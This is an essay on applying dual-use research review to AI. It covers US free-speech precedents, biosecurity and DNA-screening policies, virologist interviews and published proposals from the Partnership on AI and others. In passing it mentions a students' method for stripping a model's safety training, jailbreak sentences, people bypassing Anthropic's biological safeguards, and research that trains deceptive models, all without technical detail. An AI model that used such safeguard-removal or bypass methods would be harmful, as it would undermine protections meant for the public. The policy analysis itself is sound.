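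The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including scientific writing. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

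Judges have occasionally blocked the publication of technical information. In 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on unclassified sources. The judge temporarily blocked the article, citing the danger of nuclear war and the special law on nuclear secrets. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful, and no comparable law covers machine learning papers, so the case is weak support for restraining one.

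A funding condition avoids part of this difficulty because researchers can decline the grant and look for other money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government pay for family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not include abortion counseling. On this view, the government can decide what it funds. Biology's policies are easier still to defend because they mostly restrict experiments, which the government can regulate without regulating what researchers say about them.

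The opposing view is that a condition can silence people as effectively as an order. Stanford University made this argument in 1991, after NIH offered it an artificial heart research contract with a clause that let officials block the release of preliminary results. A federal district judge ruled for Stanford. He found the clause too vague and broad, and he did not accept that *Rust* gave the government such power over university scientists. This is only one trial court's decision, but the clause was almost exactly the kind that a strict publication rule would need.

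In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups fighting HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money. The Court held that the government may set terms for the programme it funds but may not use the money to control speech outside it. In machine learning, a condition limited to the funded project would not cover the two students, while a condition on every paper from their university would control speech that the government had not paid for.

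Supporters of a university-wide rule could point out that the biology policies already cover privately funded projects, but this precedent supports rules on experiments better than rules on papers. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make universities admit military recruiters as a condition of funding, partly because Congress could have required this directly and because the rule governed conduct. Congress could probably also directly require safety precautions for a dangerous experiment, but probably not a licence for every machine learning paper.

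Experiments and speech are also harder to separate in machine learning, because published code is both an explanation and a working tool. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The protection isn't absolute, because courts can consider what the code does as well as what it expresses. It is less clear that the First Amendment protects model weights. Some lawyers regard weights as another form of code, while others think they are closer to a machine than to an article, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read.

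Officials can use even a lawful funding condition to apply political pressure. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had unlawfully cut more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard University, partly in retaliation for protected speech. The government appealed. Researchers might reasonably worry that officials would use a dual-use clause against a university they disliked, especially if the clause's central terms were vague.

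A modest rule would have the best chance in court, such as one requiring grant holders to assess misuse and give a few days' notice before they release a narrow class of funded work, without giving an official the power to forbid publication. A conference could go further, because a private organiser can reject a paper that the government could not ban. But officials could not threaten the organiser into rejecting it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on its behalf.

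## Proposals to bring AI research under dual-use review

Some proposals to extend dual-use review to AI cover only research that bears on biology, such as training a model to design viral proteins. Others would build a similar system for AI research in general. The biological proposals have progressed further because universities already have committees that review dangerous biology research and the federal government already has policies it can amend.

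### Biological models under the 2024 and 2026 policies

Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, describe how the American government came to consider reviewing computational research. When the NSABB reviewed the older policies in 2022 and early 2023, it advised officials to keep assessing the risks of in silico research, which scientists do entirely on computers, but did not recommend extending the policies to it. The White House science office then asked the public whether such research should need review, and in 2024 the government went further than the NSABB had recommended.

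The result was section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy, which gave voluntary guidance on models that could directly enable dangerous designs. The U.S. government added that its oversight requirements would not apply to universities' voluntary reviews. A university would not break any rule by approving a worrying model or by not reviewing it at all.

The 2026 policy contains no such encouragement. It prohibits nothing before the laboratory stage unless an "entity of concern" is involved. For the U.S. government, this means research in a listed country, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The exception depends on who does the work and where, not on what the model can do. Federal money could therefore fund a model of human viruses trained in Ohio but not a far less capable model of wheat viruses trained in a listed country.

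The Ohio team would still have to compare its project with the policy's definitions, because the government counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. But research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it involves a biological agent, so a team that works only with sequence data could usually end its review at that point.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described the planned interagency group on AI and biology as an oversight body that would review how people use and develop the technology. This overstates the group's role, because the policy doesn't give it the power to review projects or require it to publish anything.

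There is a reasonable case against reviewing the models themselves. Walsh and Gronvall note that dual-use policies have traditionally governed how scientists apply a technology, not who may develop or distribute it. They also warn that judging a tool by its theoretical potential for misuse can exaggerate the risk, and prefer to consider how well it performs and how people use it. A tool for redesigning enzymes might work badly on a virus, and its developer may not know whether it does.

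The opposing argument is that someone can use a computer to explore the same changes to a pathogen that would require review in a laboratory. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use protein-design tools, calls for oversight of computational pathogen design for this reason. It describes the 2024 policy as if it were still current, but its criticism applies equally to the 2026 replacement. The most advanced models matched or exceeded human experts on the benchmark's reasoning and interpretation tasks, which suggests that this computational work now takes less expertise.

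In October 2024, a presidential memorandum directed the White House science office to write guidance on in silico biological and chemical research by April 2026. The following month, NIH asked the NSABB how to identify the risks of such research and weigh them against its benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a short overview dated 16 November, mentions neither request.

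The National Academies recommended in March 2025 that the government watch for certain datasets. If someone assembled one, officials would start checking whether models had gained the ability it might give them. This would at least give the new interagency group something specific to monitor.

### Interviews with virologists

Walsh and Gronvall also asked virologists about rules for AI in their field. They approached 84 people, most of whom had written about virology policy, and interviewed 21 between May and July 2024. They analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists, and excluded one with an epidemiologist who had little hands-on experience with viruses.

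Each conversation lasted about 45 minutes and covered the benefits and risks of AI, policymaking, and the evidence needed to show what an AI tool can do. The interviewers also asked whether scientists should be barred from doing any experiments on a computer.

Almost none of the interviewees wanted such a ban. Some thought the real risk came from laboratory work, which existing rules already covered. A few were stricter and said that researchers working on certain pathogens should expect no privacy, or that some computational experiments made sense only under restricted access. Interviewees commonly doubted that AI could make pathogens more dangerous at all, since scientists can't do so routinely. They also wondered how anyone could regulate a person sitting at a computer.

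They strongly favoured involving experts in virology and AI while officials were still drafting a policy. Many thought countries would never agree on a single set of rules but might agree on which research needed rules.

Most interviewees said they would need laboratory data to believe that a model could design a novel pathogen, and none suggested that computer results would be enough. But they also saw great risk and little benefit in making such a pathogen just to test a model. Testing models on harmless viruses partly avoids this problem. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked.

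The interviewees also found the term "novel pathogen" too vague. It could mean a slight variant of a known virus or an organism that does something nobody has seen before. Walsh and Gronvall noticed a related problem with the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Virologists have some scientific basis for predicting an experiment's outcome, but they have less basis for predicting what an AI model will do, because they often can't see how it reaches its answers.

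These interviews are a better guide to the difficulties of writing a policy than to the size of the risk. Most of the virologists did not routinely use AI. The interviewers soon dropped their planned questions about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, because so few of the virologists were familiar with it. Many expected their views to change, and the models have improved greatly since 2024. Academic virologists also have an interest in avoiding new restrictions on their field.

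*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a larger set of interviews whose participants sound more alarmed. Of 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy, 76% considered AI misuse in biology an urgent concern and 74% wanted clearer governance standards. These results are compatible with those from the smaller set of interviews, because a virologist who complains that nobody has defined "novel pathogen" also wants clearer standards. Walsh and Gronvall advised officials to settle how to assess risks and benefits before choosing particular restrictions.

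### Screening DNA orders and controlling new data

On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules, adding a new check at the point where a design is physically made. According to the Congressional Research Service, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy these molecules, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers verify the customer and the sequence, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards. The policy doesn't necessarily impose any duties on developers of AI design tools.

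The White House policy applies through federal funding, so a buyer with no federal money can still use an uncertified supplier. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for a stronger rule in June 2026, when they signed an open letter urging Congress to make screening mandatory, as Nextgov reported. An AI company gives up little by calling for regulation of the DNA industry, although Anthropic also proposed duties for AI developers that month.

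*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes intervening earlier, when laboratories create new data that could teach a model about dangerous pathogens. Like the *Science* article on biological data, it would exempt existing data. It bases its principles on the failings of earlier research oversight. It calls for clear standards because officials have sometimes told non-experts to apply vague phrases such as "reasonably anticipated". It also calls for a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them. NIH would not qualify, because it is the world's largest funder of basic research and has also run much of the oversight.

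The proposal would also bind private laboratories, not only government grantees. This is its most important difference from the 2026 policy and probably the hardest to achieve, because it would almost certainly require a new law.

Bills in the 119th Congress (2025–2027) are less ambitious. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and would address the unintended use of AI to develop biological or chemical threats. S. 4363 concerns the next national biodefence assessment, which could consider whether biosecurity rules need updating. S. 4069 would help prepare biological datasets for training AI models, so it might increase the supply of data that others want to control. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that the bills would create a committee to review AI research before publication.

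### The Partnership on AI's recommendations of 2021

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, published a proposal for AI research in general, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It appeared two years after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and a year after NeurIPS first asked authors for impact statements.

It asked researchers to report the purpose of their work, its possible consequences and the computing power they had used, and to discuss the consequences openly with colleagues. Knowing the computing power helps a reviewer estimate what an attacker would need to build a similar model. It also asked research leaders to raise possible harms while a project was still an idea, and to praise people who found risks in their own work.

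At conferences and journals, ordinary reviewers would judge whether authors had thought seriously about the consequences of their research, much as they judge whether authors have read earlier work. A separate panel with experts from several fields would consider whether a paper was too dangerous to publish as it stood. The panel could suggest redactions, a staged release, or sharing the code only with vetted people.

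Separating these jobs is a good idea because authors who fear rejection will describe fewer risks. Partly for this reason, the Partnership on AI warned panels not to rely solely on the risks authors listed.

It also expected more discussion from authors who claimed a larger contribution. Those claiming a small improvement could cite somebody else's analysis. This would save much repetitive writing, but the Partnership recognised that it might encourage authors to understate their results. It would also require very little discussion of the many small efficiency gains that together make a dangerous model affordable. To address this, the Partnership said the separate panel should deal with a small advance that pushes a harmful technology past a tipping point.

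The Partnership also suggested exploring an advisory body like the NSABB, preferably before a disaster made one necessary. It saw two weaknesses in the model. The NSABB was an American body, so other countries would need their own, and because the board reversed its advice on H5N1, it was unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice.

Another proposal was to sort AI research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels that determine how carefully a laboratory must handle a microbe. Work might go into a higher level if it made some activity vastly easier to do at scale, broke with the usual model designs, let machines impersonate people or threatened civil liberties. The two doctoral students' method for removing a model's safeguards only loosely fits these criteria. Their paper makes misuse easier, but a committee could disagree about whether it makes misuse vastly easier.

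### Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version of the DURC categories

Two researchers at the French atomic energy commission have proposed the most direct translation from biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, rewrote the NSABB's seven effects for AI that generates text, images or code. In simplified form, their categories are:

| Effect in biology | Counterpart in generative AI |
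|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Makes disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks more effective |
| Defeats immunity or vaccination | Outpaces countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Behaves in ways that people can't predict, detect or control |
| Spreads or survives more easily | Disguises malicious code or text, and produces harmful language faster than people can check it |
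| Infects new hosts | Becomes cheap enough for many more people to misuse |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people more dependent on AI and less able to trust information |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Develops abilities that cause new kinds of harm, or finds new uses for known attacks |

They anticipated the objection that germs exist in nature and AI models don't. They replied that the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either, and that the danger came from what researchers had made. They also considered nuclear research as an analogy but thought biology was closer, because uranium is scarce and closely guarded, whereas individuals and small organisations can build or adapt a language model.

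The categories are less useful for choosing which papers to review. In biology, each effect describes a change that a particular experiment might make to a particular agent, but several of the AI versions describe the technology as a whole. Language models are getting cheaper and people are coming to depend on them, whatever a single paper contributes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on language models and generative AI counts as DURC in general. If a quarter of a conference's 20,000 submissions involved such models, reviewers would have 5,000 papers of concern.

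Some of the categories could be usable if read more narrowly. A reviewer might consider whether the paper under review makes a known attack much cheaper or defeats a safeguard that currently works. The students' method would clearly qualify, since a model's safety training is about the closest equivalent to immunity in software.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis make these recommendations:

- develop standard tests of how easily people can abuse a model, and have independent testers look for unintended harm;
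- check the quality and bias of the training data;
- put hidden but detectable watermarks in AI-generated content;
- avoid filtering so heavily that the model's language becomes bland;
- agree on how developers, deployers, users and others share responsibility.

Under the recommendations, developers would publish the test results alongside the model. This would help customers and regulators, but detailed results on abuse could also show an attacker which requests work. None of the recommendations would have a committee read a research proposal or a paper, so the plan uses biology's categories but not its review procedure.

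Their account of shared responsibility is closer to the spirit of dual-use policy. They argue that researchers should not be responsible for everything people later do with a system, just as parents are not responsible forever for what their children do. Instead, they think each person along the chain should be responsible for their own contribution to a particular harm. That is fair to researchers, but if an anonymous person downloads the weights and causes harm, there may be nobody else to hold responsible.

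Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that a DURC label could obstruct open publication of models, make results harder to reproduce and burden less established teams. They attribute the NSABB's limited influence on biologists partly to its language, because the board asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They also admit that experts disagree about risks and benefits in biology and would also disagree in AI. One catalogue lists 21 kinds of harm from language models, but the benefits are hard to measure because developers build the models without a specific purpose.

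They see two further limits as inherent in the framework. It looks only a few years ahead, so it would miss slow changes such as the effect of AI on language and culture. It also relies on government funding, which most large developers don't need, and a rule in one country would not stop misuse in another. They suggest no other way to make developers comply, and defend the framework partly for its symbolic and political value. That argument might have been reasonable in 2023, when governments were only starting to take the subject seriously, but it is much weaker now that California, New York and the European Union have binding laws on AI models.

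### Newer proposals for particular kinds of research

More recent proposals tend to be narrower. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) revives the idea of risk levels for experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to deceive. A project at a higher level must keep all the safeguards of the levels below. A project's level depends on its risk profile, not the researchers' intent, because a technique that produces deception can work just as well outside the original project. The assessment covers five principles from an existing ethical framework: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability".

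The narrow subject is an advantage because a team normally knows whether it is training a model to deceive. The five principles are less precise, so two reviewers who agree on what an experiment does could easily disagree on how much it threatens autonomy.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists institutional dual-use review among many safeguards for AI systems that plan and carry out research. Others include checks on users, logs of what they do, human approval for high-risk experiments and limits on an AI's ability to buy materials. Approving individual experiments would be a big change from biology, where committees usually approve whole projects, but it may become necessary if a system can change its plan several times in an afternoon.

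Brenneis would rely mainly on scientists governing themselves, while Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would give governments a larger role. The Congressional Research Service reports that, under the framework, developers of the most advanced models would test them for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Papers would be relevant only if they changed what developers had to test.

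The main proposals would work as follows:

| Proposal | What someone reviews | Who reviews it | When | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy, section 6.2.2 | Models that directly enable dangerous designs | The researcher's institution | Before the research and before sharing results | None; voluntary |
| 2026 policy | Laboratory work based on a computer's design | University review entity and federal review body | Before funding | Terms of federal funding |
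| DNA screening policy of November 2026 | Customers and sequences | Certified suppliers | When a customer places an order | Terms of federal funding |
| *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* | New pathogen data | A neutral arbiter | When laboratories create the data | Rules that reach beyond grantees |
| Partnership on AI | Research ideas and papers | Research leaders, then a separate expert panel | Early in the project and before publication | Rules of institutions and conferences |
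| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Models and training data | Developers and independent testers | By the time of release | Voluntary commitments or law |

Only the Partnership on AI's plan would have a reviewer examine ordinary machine learning papers. Conferences have adopted parts of it, such as checklists and ethics reviewers.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Opponents of restrictions often argue that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers. This belief is well established in computer security, where people who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer, wait for a fix and then publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether the same reasoning holds for AI.

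Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders because attackers could probably find the flaw themselves, programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often harder to repair because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. A software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice, which they have good reason to do.

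Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. An attacker gains most if he is skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which they call the "Goldilocks zone". The attackers in this zone differ for each part of a release. A new insight helps people who are very capable, code helps those who couldn't write it themselves, and weights help those who can't afford the training. A reviewer who knows which attackers she is worried about can therefore choose what to withhold.

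Defenders gain from a paper if they learn something new from it, an effective defence exists and they can easily spread that defence. Large technology companies may gain little, because they employ many researchers who could have made the discovery themselves. Automatic detection of AI-generated content may not help defenders much. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect such text. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, and an attacker with the detector could have done the same.

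Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This reverses the usual objection, but they support it with arguments and examples rather than a count of papers or attacks. They also set aside all benefits of publication other than security, such as faster science and economic growth, which could make a paper well worth publishing even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

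The examples date from a time when the main worry was fake text. Some newer attacks are much closer to software flaws. If somebody finds a sentence that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, the company can fix the model on its servers for every user at once. The two students' paper could therefore help people defend a model on a company's servers and help others attack one with public weights.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same result. They argue that researchers should make the decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could use the others as a reason to publish, and nobody would hold anything back. This argument is persuasive for a conference that sets a rule for thousands of authors, but less helpful to a student who knows that a rival will ignore the rule next week.

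### Chilled research and the choice of judges

Review can discourage research even if it rejects nothing. The Partnership on AI expected some scientists to resent reviews that were slow, opaque or easy to game, and worried that reviews would take time from research and ordinary peer review. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that the German and Austrian constitutions protect freedom of research, which they see as something that will always be weighed against arguments from risk. In response to these concerns, both proposals recommend keeping restrictions in proportion to the danger. The Partnership would also test and revise its recommendations, but this would work only if somebody counted the projects researchers had abandoned as well as the risks found.

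Access restrictions can also hinder legitimate scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards and its limits on use from certain regions. The Congressional Research Service notes that they were working scientists and that the company didn't claim they meant harm. The incident may show that the safeguards were too weak, or that they were blocking the wrong people. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* favours tiers of access based on verified research credentials, which might have given some of these scientists legitimate access.

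Impartial reviewers are also hard to find. Many of the people qualified to assess an AI paper work for companies that compete with its authors. A reviewer could delay a rival's result, or learn a valuable method from it before anyone else. The Partnership on AI worried that companies judging their own work would discuss minor risks at length to distract from risks in their main business, or describe a trade secret as a safety precaution. It suggested that authors disclose their funding and any changes their employer had made to the paper, and that the field build a database of experts from other disciplines.

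Disclosure would expose some conflicts of interest without removing them. A neutral arbiter like the one *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes would be better, but it would need AI experts who neither worked for the leading companies nor hoped to, and there may be few of them. Paying retired researchers or academics with no company ties would help, though they might know less about the newest models.

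Another objection is that withholding results concentrates knowledge in the organisations that already have most of it. A large company can still use a method it keeps private, but a university or a developer in a poorer country cannot. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness lets outsiders see what happens inside AI laboratories and hold them to account. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that too much secrecy can obstruct international cooperation and independent safety research, and would restrict only exceptionally dangerous instructions.

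The usual reply to concerns about restricting access is to share the restricted material with approved researchers. This spreads the knowledge a little more widely, but whoever approves the researchers decides who can compete or criticise. If a company controls access to the evidence about its own model, critics need the company's permission to check its claims.
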